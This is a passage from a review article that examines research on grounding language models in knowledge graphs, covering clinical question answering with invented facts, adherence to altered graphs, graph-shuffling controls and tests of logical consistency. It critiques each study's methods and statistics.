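| gpt-4o-mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| gpt-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 |

On MedQA, no change exceeded 3.4 points, and most were losses. With 150 to 200 questions, the margins of error were four to seven points, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. On the invented facts, every model went from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. The average gain across three separately generated sets was about 77 points.

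Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that the graph didn't help on MedQA because the models had already learned what it contains. That is plausible for GPT-5.2, which had little room to improve. It's much less convincing for GPT-4.1-nano, which got 29% of the questions wrong without the graph and 27% wrong with it. If the model had missed those questions because it lacked a fact, a graph containing that fact should have helped. Perhaps the graph lacked the necessary facts, the queries missed them, or the model had trouble reasoning about the patient. The queries returned something for 82% of the questions, but it may not have been what was needed to answer them. Running the lookup program on MedQA would have helped show how many questions the graph could answer, but the study reports the program's results only for simpler questions.

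A pilot with eight questions had suggested that the graph helps weaker models more. It appeared to raise the weakest model's score by 25 points and lower the strongest model's by 12.5, with a steady decline in between. On eight questions, those changes amount to two more correct answers and one fewer. The pattern vanished when Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used 200 questions, and to their credit, they reported this.

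Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also mixed known and novel facts in one graph, with 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease and 80 invented ones. On the textbook facts, all four models scored 100% with or without the graph. On the invented facts, the models scored between 22.5% and 32.5% without the graph and 100% with it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru call this their cleanest test, but they had picked textbook facts that the models reliably know. The graph therefore couldn't raise those scores, and that half of the test is useful only for showing that the graph did no harm.

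The lookup program also scored 100% on both halves. It was written for this form of question, so it did not have to turn ordinary language into a query. Even so, the result shows that the language model needed to do little to answer these questions, since each could be answered by finding one stored fact.

Another test used 40 invented facts that appeared only in written passages, with two questions about each. The models scored 20% without the passage and 100% either with it in the prompt or after a model had extracted the fact into the graph. The gain therefore came from the information, not from the graph format. The graph did save money, because extraction took 40 calls to a language model and answering from the text took 80. All of that saving came from reusing each extracted fact for a second question. The plain-text condition was also easy, since the prompt already contained the right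 passage and no software had to search for it.

### New facts that a model can guess

Recent facts may be a poor substitute for invented ones, because models can sometimes answer questions about them without being given the facts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested models on 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. When asked which drug treats a given condition, the models got about 84% right without the graph.

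Their explanation is that drug names contain clues. International naming rules assign endings to classes of drugs, so a name ending in "-penem" suggests an antibiotic and one ending in "-trelvir" an antiviral. The models failed reliably on only one drug, pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no clue to the rare blood cancer it treats. They got it right once in 12 attempts, while the lookup program and the grounded models answered correctly.

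Besides guessing from a drug's name, a model may also have read about a drug approved after its training ended, because drugs usually go through years of published trials before approval. The models were right about navepegritide, a drug for a form of dwarfism, about half the time and about a drug for Hunter syndrome about 83% of the time, although neither name reveals much. Either way, a fact's date is a poor guide to whether a model can answer a question about it, so testers need the ungrounded arm to find out.

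Invented names avoid these clues, but they can make a text harder to work with. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, but kept the logic intact, so that casualty figures still added up and events stayed in order. All nine models did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. GPT-OSS-20B lost seven points on these questions, and seven even when the document stated the answer outright.

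The models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so reciting remembered facts doesn't fully explain the result. Unfamiliar material seems to be harder to reason about for some other reason. That difficulty can't have mattered much in the clinical study, where grounded scores were close to 100%. In a harder test, though, a low score on invented facts might lead an experimenter to underestimate how well the model uses a graph about familiar things.

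### Checking the grader

Before testing the graph, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tried to reproduce an earlier medical study and found a problem with scoring. HealthBench is a set of health questions with free-text answers, which a grader scores against physician-written criteria. The earlier study reported a score of about 88 for a leading model, but on the full test, HealthBench's own ideal answers scored only about 47, and GPT-5.2 scored 46.5.

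A harsh grader could have caused this, so they compared their grader's decisions with those of physicians and found 82.5% agreement, about the same as for HealthBench's original grader. The likelier explanation is that the 88 came from Consensus, a smaller version of the test with fewer criteria and no penalties, on which GPT-5.2 scored 90.9. They also found that a bug in their grader had lowered the scores by mixing up "criterion not met" with an unreadable verdict.

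Their argument that no model could score 88 when the ideal answer scores 47 is slightly overstated. On Consensus, the ideal answers scored about 82, less than GPT-5.2 did, so a model can score higher than the ideal answers. Still, scoring some answers of known quality takes little effort, and without this check a reader could easily mistake 47 for a bad result.

### Following a graph that contradicts training

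In *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Dell'Oro counted how often models repeated false triples from altered graphs, which Sui and colleagues had not done for their damaged graphs. Dell'Oro took 1,462 questions from WebQSP, a public dataset that pairs each question with part of a knowledge graph, and made four altered versions. Each version replaced the correct answer everywhere in the graph, so the graph remained internally consistent.

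In the "slight", "significant" and "comical" versions, a language model invented replacements that were progressively further from the truth. Years moved by 3, 30 or 100. In the fourth version, a meaningless string of eight characters replaced each name. Dell'Oro then sorted the answers into three groups:

- *Adherent* answers match the altered graph.
- *Resistant* answers match the original, true answer.
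- *Incorrect* answers match neither.

The thesis compares three ways of finding paths in the graph. In Think on Graph, the model explores the graph step by step. With GPT-4.1-nano, this method found no path for 77% of questions, so its results are weak evidence about adherence. Graph-constrained reasoning, a method from Luo and colleagues, restricts the output to paths that exist. Reasoning on Graphs predicts a sequence of relations and then looks it up in the graph. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1-nano writing the final answer.

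| Version of the graph | Graph-constrained: adherent | Graph-constrained: resistant | Reasoning on Graphs: adherent | Reasoning on Graphs: resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | – | 80% | – |
| Slight | 64% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Significant | 52% | 11% | 39% | 20% |
| Comical | 63% | 10% | 42% | 25% |
| Meaningless strings | 24% | 21% | 7% | 35% |

An answer that adheres to the original graph is also true. The remaining answers in each row were incorrect. In the altered versions, at least 70% of the non-adherent answers came after the software had found a correct path, even though the prompts included instructions to follow the supplied material.

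The model's prior knowledge doesn't seem to explain the failures of adherence well. In the slight version with graph-constrained reasoning, counting only questions for which the software found a correct path, adherence was 72% where the model had known the true answer without the graph and 67% where it hadn't. If prior knowledge were the main obstacle, adherence should have been lower where the model knew the answer. However, the split between the two groups is unreliable. Dell'Oro checked 100 of the ungrounded answers marked wrong and judged 44 acceptable, because the reference answers were incomplete or out of date. Many questions in the "didn't know" group therefore belong in the other one.

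The collapse with meaningless strings is easier to understand, because a graph entry that gives a country's language as "9f3a01bc" looks like a database error. The clinical study got 99–100% with invented names, but its questions were about invented diseases, so the models had no learned answer to give instead, and the right name was one of four options. How readily a model accepts an unknown fact thus depends on what the fact looks like and how the question is asked.

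GPT-4.1, the larger model, followed the meaningless strings more often than the small model, at 41% with graph-constrained reasoning. But Dell'Oro tested it on only 86 questions, and the confidence interval is 30% to 51%. On the slight version, its adherence was 60%, about the same as the small model's.

Conflict seems to matter less when the model doesn't have to answer a question. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares true, altered and fictional triples about Czech and Slovak topics in a task where models turn triples into text. Altered triples lowered the ratings by only 0.05 on a five-point scale when Kimi K3 was the judge, but the effect was three to four times larger with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. The study treats Kimi K3 as the better judge because its ratings agree with those of human annotators, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about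 studies that rely on a single judge.

### Changing the evidence and keeping the question

Altering the answer is one of several useful changes to a graph. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses five versions of the graph for each of 4,028 questions about Wikidata facts. The question and its four options, one of which is always "insufficient information", stay the same, so differences in accuracy between versions can't come from some questions being harder. The table shows the versions for the paper's example question, "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?", and gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B when it was always given retrieved triples.

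| Version | Change to the graph | Answer counted as right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Euro | 60.9% |
| Broken | A necessary triple is missing | Insufficient information | 54.6% |
| Similar distractors | Adds the French franc as a former currency | Euro | 59.3% |
| Well-connected distractors | Adds nodes with many links, such as the EU | Euro | 59.9% |
| Swapped | The French franc replaces the euro | French franc | 42.4% |

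Distractors lowered the model's score by less than two points, while swapping the answer lowered it by more than 18. Even with a clean graph the model got only 61% right, so much of the swapped score's shortfall from 100% isn't due to conflict. In the broken and swapped versions, "euro" counts as wrong although it's true, because these scores measure adherence to the graph. For the broken graph, adherence includes admitting that the evidence is incomplete.

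Pham and colleagues then trained a small network that adds notes about which triples are most relevant and how they connect. The model received the whole graph with or without these notes. The notes raised accuracy on clean graphs from 62.8% to 69.0% and on swapped graphs by 7.6 points, but lowered it on broken graphs from 55.4% to 47.4%. The triples left in the broken graphs were still relevant to the question, and highlighting them apparently made the model more likely to answer when it should have declined.

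Adding a check on whether the graph contained enough evidence raised the broken-graph score to 67.9%. This improvement is hard to trust because, as Pham and colleagues point out, about 99% of the broken graphs contained the words "Unknown entity". The check may have learned to look for that phrase rather than for a missing link. It also made the model decline to answer too often when the graph contained similar distractors, so the model's accuracy on those graphs was two points lower than that of the model with no notes.

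### Two ways to shuffle a graph

Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, describes two ways to shuffle the facts in any graph. Here is what they might do to four true triples:

| Original | After re-pairing endpoints | After swapping tails |
|---|---|---|
| Arica, located in, Chile | Lima, located in, Chile | Arica, located in, Peru |
| Santiago, capital of, Chile | Arica, capital of, Peru | Santiago, capital of, Peru |
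| Lima, capital of, Peru | Cusco, capital of, Peru | Lima, capital of, Chile |
| Cusco, located in, Peru | Santiago, located in, Chile | Cusco, located in, Chile |

To re-pair the endpoints:

1. Write the four subjects in one list and the four objects in another, and leave the relations where they are.
2. Put each list in a random order, independently of the other.
3. Read off the new triples row by row.

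To swap tails (another name for objects):

1. Pick two triples at random and exchange their objects. Exchanging the objects of the second and third triples makes Santiago the capital of Peru and Lima the capital of Chile.
2. Repeat many times. Syed makes ten swaps per triple, which would be 40 here. The table shows the result after just one more swap, between the first and fourth triples.

Both procedures preserve the number of links into and out of each node, so Chile and Peru still have two incoming links each, and every city still has one outgoing link. This matters because well-connected nodes can attract attention regardless of what the links mean. Swapping tails also keeps each subject with its relation, so Santiago is still the capital of something, whereas re-pairing breaks that connection.

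The example also shows two ways a shuffle can fail. Re-pairing produced a true statement, that Santiago is located in Chile. Swapping tails made all four triples false, but a program that looks up the capital of Arica's country now goes to Peru and then to Santiago, the right answer, because the two swaps only exchanged the countries' names. An experimenter can catch such cases by running the lookup program on the shuffled graph and setting aside questions it still answers correctly. Small graphs are especially risky because they allow few arrangements. Two Chiles and two Perus can be assigned to four rows in only six ways, so a long series of random swaps would restore the original about one time in six.

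Syed tested these shuffles on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, rather than on language models. The program had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the graph ruled out pointless actions. With a simple learner, the learning-speed score was 0.38 with the correct graph, 0.29 after re-pairing, 0.21 after swapping tails and 0.26 with no graph. The benefit evidently depended on which things the graph connected. Syed presents tail swapping as the stronger control, but it adds less than this suggests because both methods preserve the number of links.

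Other experiments use the same name for a different kind of shuffling. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns scientific hypotheses, leaves the entities in place and shuffles the relation labels. This might turn the first triple into "Arica, capital of, Chile". This shuffling tests whether the model uses the type of relation as well as which entities appear together.

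In *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffled the order of the material. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict how many steps apart two nodes are, from one to five. Instead of written triples, the model received up to 32 learned tokens, each a list of numbers representing one node. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers in a single run with 1,000 questions per graph.

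| Graph | Tokens in order | No graph | Tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP (publications) | 34.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| Biomedical | 57.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GoodReads (books) | 76.6 | 9.8 | 34.2 |
| PubMed (citations) | 52.0 | 19.5 | 51.3 |

With the biomedical graph removed, the model did almost as well. Guessing would score 20%, so the model must have used other information, perhaps from the question itself. Without the no-graph comparison, a reader would have credited the graph with the whole 57.8%. On PubMed, shuffling made almost no difference, but it changed only the order of the tokens and not their content, so this doesn't show that the model ignored the facts. Re-pairing the links might have had a much larger effect.

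The scores below 20% on DBLP and GoodReads are lower than a model would get by guessing among the valid answers, so they need a different explanation. Any answer other than a single valid number counted as wrong, and on DBLP the model sometimes produced long strings of digits, so part of the damage from the shuffle was to the format of the answers.

### Does a graph help only with facts a model can't know or infer?

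Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that grounding helps to the extent that a fact is neither in a model's training data nor something the model can infer. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) is a good test of this, because it uses 125 questions about Wikidata facts that were almost certainly in the training data of all six models. If the conclusion were right as stated, the graph should have helped little.

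Providing the graph raised scores by 0.81 on questions that need one triple and by 0.52 on those that need two, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. Some of this gain is artificial, because the prompts in both arms limited the model to the provided facts and the no-graph arm provided none. That instruction cut the no-graph score from 0.299 to 0.035. When the models could also use their own knowledge, the gains were still 0.70 and 0.23, although the wording of the prompts then differed somewhat between the arms.

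Canedo first put the restrictive instruction only in the graph arm, and the graph appeared to harm answers that needed three or four steps. He retracted this finding after he matched the prompts. The instructions have to match across arms and also leave the ungrounded model free to answer.

The large gains make sense if we distinguish what was in a model's training data from what the model can recall. Without a graph, the six models averaged only 0.23 on the one- and two-step questions. Wikidata contains many obscure facts, and a model may have been trained on many of them without being able to produce them on request. The conclusion is more defensible if "known" means the model can answer the question unaided.

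With that change, however, half of the conclusion becomes true by definition, because a graph can't raise accuracy on questions that a model always gets right. The other half, that a graph helps when the model doesn't know the answer, is an empirical claim. It holds only if the software finds the right triples, the model bases its answer on them, and the difficulty is a missing fact. GPT-4.1-nano's errors on MedQA and the meaningless strings in the Milan thesis are cases where at least one of these conditions failed.

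A wrong graph is also more dangerous when the model lacks knowledge of its own. Canedo gave the models triples that belonged to a different question and allowed them to use what they knew. They scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. The models would have failed the others anyway, but the difference means that their resilience on the first group came from memory, which would not protect a hospital whose private records are wrong.

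Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that their tests cover only the two extremes, facts that a model fully knows and facts it can't know. Several kinds of case between them remain untested:

- **Facts that a model gets right some of the time.** Navepegritide is one example, but a handful of drugs is too few to show how the benefit changes as knowledge weakens. An experimenter could ask each question 20 times without the graph, group the questions by the share of right answers, and measure the gain in each group. The baseline should come from a fresh set of runs. Otherwise, questions that landed in the lowest group through bad luck would seem to improve even if the graph did nothing.
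- **Facts that have changed since training.** Altered facts imitate these imperfectly, because a model that resists an altered fact is right about the world, while one that resists an update is wrong. A model might accept a new prime minister much more readily than an Eiffel Tower in Rome.
- **Questions that combine a known fact with an unknown one.** The mixed clinical test put known and novel facts in the same graph, but each question needed only one of them.
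- **Real private records.** These have informative names, gaps and errors, all of which the invented graph lacked. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru recommend grounding models in exactly this kind of data, but they leave testing it on a real clinical graph to future work.

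## Tests of logical consistency

The experiments so far scored each answer by itself, while tests of logical consistency score groups of related answers.

In these tests, a knowledge graph can ground the model, as in the earlier experiments, or supply triples that software turns into questions. Most of the published tests use the graph only to generate questions. This can show how often a model contradicts itself, but not whether grounding would help.

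### When yes-or-no answers are consistent

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, give formal conditions. Let $M(q)$ be 1 if the model accepts the claim $q$ and 0 if it rejects it. The model is consistent on the claims $p$ and $q$ if

$$M(\neg q) = \neg M(q)$$

$$M(p \wedge q) = M(p) \wedge M(q)$$

$$M(p \vee q) = M(p) \vee M(q)$$

The model has to give opposite answers to a claim and its negation. It has to accept "p and q" exactly when it accepts both parts, and "p or q" exactly when it accepts at least one. These conditions also cover longer statements, because "not", "and" and "or" are enough to express all of propositional logic.

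Ghosh and colleagues gave Llama2-7B a list of triples from Freebase, a large public graph, and asked whether (Vietnam, capital, Hanoi) was correct. The model answered yes. It answered no for (Vietnam, capital, Sorkh Qaleh), where Sorkh Qaleh is a place in Iran, so the two answers were consistent. Its answers were inconsistent for a claim containing "and". It accepted that artistic gymnastics is played in Brazil and was a sport at the 2012 Olympics, but rejected the part about Brazil when asked about each part separately.

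In the Vietnam pair, Ghosh and colleagues negate the fact by swapping in an object that makes the triple false, rather than by using the ordinary negation, "Hanoi is not the capital of Vietnam". Consistency here depends on how the negation is formed, although they say it doesn't. A model that rejected both Hanoi and Sorkh Qaleh would fail the test, yet its answers wouldn't contradict each other, since the capital could be somewhere else.

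A model can also accept two claims without contradicting itself. In the paper's example of inconsistency, Llama2-7B accepted one claim that the Golden Globe for best director had honoured *Born on the Fourth of July* and another that it had honoured *Chamada a Cobrar*. The second claim is false, but both could have been true, because the award has honoured many films. On these pairs, the "consistency" score therefore measures whether the model can tell a true triple from a false one.

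### One model with and without a graph

Ghosh and colleagues compared consistency with and without a graph for only one model, Llama2-7B. The model judged pairs of true and false Freebase triples, either alone or with a list of nearby triples. With the list, accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.88 and consistency from 0.03 to 0.77. The model dates from 2023, so these levels are outdated, but the relation between accuracy and consistency is still instructive.

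At first sight, the graph did twice as much for consistency (74 points) as for accuracy (37 points). To see why this is misleading, let $B$ be the share of pairs with both answers right, $W$ the share with both wrong, and $O$ the share with exactly one right. Each pair has one true and one false triple, so the model's two answers differ only when both are right or both are wrong. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = B + \frac{O}{2}, \qquad \text{consistency} = B + W = 1 - O$$

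Without the graph, $O$ is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, $B$ is 0.51 − 0.485 = 0.025, and $W$ is the remaining 0.005. With the graph, $O$ falls to 0.23, $B$ rises to 0.765, and $W$ stays at 0.005.

The ungrounded model's consistency of 0.03 means that it gave the same answer to both triples in 97% of pairs. Random answers would have scored about 0.50, so the low score comes from the model giving one answer almost regardless of the triple. With the graph, nearly all of the gain in consistency comes from pairs that the model now gets entirely right, so it is a gain in accuracy.

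Combining the two formulas makes the dependence explicit:

$$\text{consistency} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1 + 2W$$

At an accuracy of 0.88, consistency can range from 0.76 to 1, and the measured 0.77 is close to the minimum. The ungrounded score is at its minimum too. Ghosh and colleagues also tested three small models on three graphs, always with triples supplied. In all nine combinations, consistency on simple pairs was within 0.02 of the minimum that accuracy allowed, so the consistency column adds almost no information to the accuracy scores.

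The comparison also lacked a lookup baseline. The list of triples was supposed to include the true triple, so a program that searched for an exact match would have scored close to 100% on both measures.

For larger models, Ghosh and colleagues report results only with the graph. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the two published scores, so rounding could make them wrong by about a point.

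| Model, with graph | Accuracy | Consistency | Both right | Both wrong | One right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 88% | 77% | 76.5% | 0.5% | 23% |
| Llama2-70B | 77% | 53% | 53% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama2-70B, extra instruction | 99% | 99% | 98.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 91% | 86.5% | 4.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, extra instruction | 98% | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |

The extra instruction told the model to answer yes if the triple was in the list and no otherwise. Evidently, Llama2-70B could already find a triple in a list but had misinterpreted the task. A similar instruction lowered Llama2-7B's consistency from 76% in the main experiment to 64%.

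GPT-4o's first row implies that the model rejected the true triple and accepted the false one in 4.5% of pairs, which is strange because the much weaker Llama2-7B hardly ever did so. The result may be real, but an error in the published table would also explain it.

### Accuracy guarantees consistency, but not the reverse

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a model that is right about a claim and its negation must be consistent on them. Let $T(q)$ be 1 if $q$ is true and 0 if it is false, so that $T(\neg q) = \neg T(q)$. If the model is right both times, its answers equal the truth values, and

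$$M(\neg q) = T(\neg q) = \neg T(q) = \neg M(q)$$

The proof for "and" and "or" works the same way, because the truth of the whole statement depends on the truth of its parts exactly as the conditions require. The model has to be right about every part as well as the whole. In the gymnastics example, it was right about the whole but inconsistent because it was wrong about Brazil.

A model can be consistent without being accurate, and not only in made-up cases. Ghosh and colleagues tested Gemma-2B on claims in ordinary English from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset, and wrote a negation of each claim by hand. Accuracy was 73% and consistency 95%, so the model was wrong about both the claim and its negation in roughly a quarter of cases. Consistency was near the top of the range possible at that accuracy.

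Llama2-13B gives an even starker example with one of De Morgan's laws, which states that "not (p or q)" is equivalent to "not p and not q". The model accepted both forms every time, so its consistency was 100% but its accuracy was 25%. A model that always says yes would score 25% if the four combinations of truth values for p and q are equally common, since both forms are true only when p and q are both false.

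### Compound claims and fine-tuning

A bias toward answering yes lowers some consistency scores and raises others. A model that always said yes would score 0% on pairs of true and false triples, but 100% on claims with "and" or "or", since it would accept both the whole claim and its parts.

Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) three small models on 4,000 claims from Freebase, a knowledge graph, along with the right answers. The models received triples from the graph both before and after fine-tuning. The researchers didn't use NELL, another knowledge graph, for training.

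| Model and type of claim | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, "and", Freebase | 39% | 87% | 47% | 86% |
| Llama2-7B, "or", Freebase | 78% | 81% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemma-2B, "or", Freebase | 73% | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Gemma-2B, "or", NELL | 75% | 88% | 98% | 87% |
| Average of all 21 results | 69% | 88% | 74% | 88% |

On average both scores rose, as expected from the proof, because the training rewarded right answers. But in the three "or" rows, accuracy rose and consistency fell. Before training, Gemma-2B's scores on NELL were close to the 75% accuracy and 100% consistency of a model that always answers yes. Once it started to reject claims, it got more of them right, but its answers could also contradict each other. With 200 tokens of triples instead of 1,000, however, fine-tuning raised both of Gemma-2B's scores on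 Freebase "or" claims.

GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, reached 95% consistency on claims with a single "and" or "or". On claims of the form "p or (q and r)", its accuracy was 76% and its consistency 87%. Therefore, at least 11% of its answers to these claims were wrong but consistent with its answers about each claim's parts.

On chains of two relations, GPT-4o was much more accurate than Gemma-2B (94% against 55%) but less consistent (64% against 76%). However, the test is flawed because it treats "Oceania contains New Zealand, and New Zealand contains Auckland" as equivalent to "Oceania contains Auckland", when the first statement implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first. For example, "Oceania contains France, and France contains Auckland" is false, but "Oceania contains Auckland" is true, and the test would count correct answers to both as a contradiction. The test also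 had only 100 questions.

### Graphs that write the questions

*Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models* (Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay, 2024) introduced KonTest, an early test of this kind. KonTest follows links in Wikidata to get a path such as Kinawley–Ulster–Ireland, then writes two yes-or-no questions with the same meaning for each pair of places on the path. It checks whether the two answers match, either in separate conversations or within one. It also checks whether a model that places Kinawley in Ulster and Ulster in Ireland also places Kinawley in Ireland. Across GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 and Falcon, KonTest found errors in 1,917 of 9,979 tests (19.2%).

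In the Kinawley example, one of GPT-3.5's failures, the model answered yes to the first two links and no to the third. But Ulster is divided between the Republic of Ireland and the United Kingdom, and Kinawley lies on the border. Someone who takes "Ireland" to mean the state could reasonably give all three answers, because "in" only carries over from one link to the next when each place lies wholly inside the next.

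KonTest also asks only about links that exist in the graph, so a model that always answered yes would get a perfect score. *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (2022) had already found that some small models were so biased toward "yes" that they could outperform larger ones, and it added questions whose answer is no.

In *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Uceda-Sosa, Chang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by counting contradictions and errors separately. They used Wikidata concept hierarchies in eight fields to write about 30,000 questions, in roughly 6,000 groups. Most groups contain four versions of a question about the same link, such as "Is A a type of B?" and "Is every kind of A also a B?". Some of the links are false, so the right answer to every question about them is no.

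Models including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B gave both yes and no answers to about 10% of the groups. For about another 2%, the answers were uniform but disagreed with the graph. A model that always said yes would have no mixed groups but would disagree with the graph much more often. Larger and newer models were not clearly more consistent.

A single stray answer makes a whole group inconsistent, so the rate can reach 10% on such simple questions even when few individual answers are wrong. If errors were independent, a model that answered 2.6% of questions wrongly would fail about 10% of groups of four. Rates from tests with different group sizes therefore aren't comparable. Answers about music genres were unusually inconsistent, and that field also had the largest groups, with about six questions each.

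Wikidata, the reference for these tests, can also be wrong. In music, 100 links accounted for almost half of all disagreements between the models and Wikidata. Many of these links involved folk and country music, and "country music" can mean either folk music in general or a specifically North American genre. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues sensibly treat such disagreements as a way to find doubtful parts of the graph.

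### Consistency measured by probabilities

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, also write their tests from knowledge graphs, but they don't ask the model questions. They look at how likely a model is to continue "A golden retriever is a" with "dog" or with "mammal". They rescale these probabilities to allow for the many other words that could follow, and treat the results as the chances that the model accepts each claim. If the chances are $P_1$ for "dog" and $P_2$ for "mammal", the rule "if it's a dog, it's a mammal" holds with probability

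$$1 - P_1(1 - P_2)$$

The model passes if this exceeds 0.75, which is the value when both chances are 0.5.

Larger models often did worse. The pass rate on such rules fell from 80% for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, to 45% for the one with 12 billion. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason less well, and their formula supports this warning. A model that barely recognises either fact, with $P_1 = P_2 = 0.1$, scores 0.91 and passes, while one that recognises both, with $P_1 = 0.9$ and $P_2 = 0.7$, scores 0.73 and fails. People also write that a golden retriever is a dog far more often than that it's a mammal, and a better predictor of text will reflect this.

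A model cannot pass the negation test by giving a low probability to both a claim and its negation. Every model's pass rate on this test was between 16% and 23%, with no clear effect of model size. All the models were base models, trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions, so the results may not apply to the models people use.

### Supplying the facts that settle the answer

Uceda-Sosa, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, used software to generate questions about medical specialists from a small piece of the Wikidata graph, then added material from the graph to the prompt. They report that this significantly improved the performance of open models of several sizes. But because the questions and the added material came from the same graph, the models could have improved by reading off answers, just as Llama2-7B could.

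In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to compare every pair in a set, for example which of two historical figures came first. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline fits its answers, so at least one must be wrong. The inconsistency score is roughly the share of answers one would have to reverse to get a possible order. On three sets of dates, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1% and 10% and Llama-3-8B between 24% and 27%.

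When the prompt contains enough facts to settle every comparison, only one order is consistent with them, and any departure from it is a mistake. The inconsistency score then equals the error rate under Lin and colleagues' formula. The same applies to a grounded model whose graph contains all the answers.

Their results with supplied facts still show that the form of the facts matters. GPT-4o made no errors about a fictional map when given the coordinates of each point, but it got about 73% of the comparisons wrong when given the same map as a chain of steps from each point to the next. The reasoning model o4-mini got at most about 3% wrong. Triples resemble the chain more than the coordinates, so a grounded model could have every fact it needs and still contradict itself when combining them.

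### Training models to be consistent

Contradictions are also common in tests that don't use a graph. *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026) restated logic problems in equivalent forms and checked whether a model's verdict changed. Six widely used models were inconsistent on 21% to 29% of the 3,091 groups of problems.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should train models for consistency directly. Ordinary training scores each answer by itself. One of their proposals is to add a term that scores answers together:

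$$\max_\theta \; \Big[ \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, \ldots, x_n, y_1, \ldots, y_n)\big] \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the ordinary objective. The function $\phi$ is 0 if the answers $y$ to the questions $x$ are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and $\lambda$ sets how much $\phi$ counts. The ordinary objective is still needed because consistency alone has trivial solutions, such as a model that never outputs a claim it could contradict.

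Their rule for facts is that a model must give opposite verdicts on two statements that contradict each other. This has the same problem as the swapped objects. "Lima is the capital of Chile" and "Arica is the capital of Chile" contradict each other, and the rule would penalise a model for correctly calling both false. The rule works in their own example, where one of the statements is a fact that the model has just learned. In general, it should only forbid the model from calling both statements true.

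Software can also enforce consistency while a model answers. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a method that queries a model about a hypothesis and its negation, then uses the logical link between them to revise the answers. This improved the accuracy of both models tested, mainly by replacing "unknown" with a definite answer where the premises supported one.

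### The missing comparison

| Study | Models | Use of the graph | Consistency measured with and without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Llama2-7B | Examiner and aid | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Llama2-70B, GPT-4o | Examiner and aid | Only with |
| Uceda-Sosa and colleagues, 2024 | Open models from 2022 and 2023 | Examiner and aid | Yes |
| Rajan and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2, Falcon | Examiner | Only without |
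| Uceda-Sosa and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and others | Examiner | Only without |
| Richardson and colleagues | Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 | Examiner | Only without |

In these studies, every model tested both with and without a graph dates from 2023 or earlier. Experimenters have compared newer models such as GPT-5.2 in both conditions, but for factual accuracy rather than logical consistency. Even recent work on consistency and graphs does not always test whether the model's answers are consistent. Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Less but Sufficient*, gave graph material to seven open models and checked the supplied facts for conflicts, but scored the answers by whether they exactly matched the reference answers.

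The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the questions from 2025 are public. An experimenter could tell a current model that a cardiac surgeon is a surgeon and that a surgeon is a medical specialist, but withhold the link between cardiac surgeons and medical specialists. A better answer about that link would require the model to combine facts, whereas Llama2-7B only had to find one. Reporting the shares of groups with all answers right, all wrong and mixed would show whether any gain in consistency was more than a gain in accuracy. The experiment could also supply a false link in a separate condition. A model that applied it throughout would become more consistent but less accurate.

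## Ethical judgements with and without supplied norms or values

A norm seldom settles a moral question as directly as a triple about Santiago can settle a question about the capital of Chile, because someone still has to decide whether the norm applies to the case and whether anything outweighs it. A model given norms therefore has more left to work out than one given facts, and more chances to be misled by what it is given.

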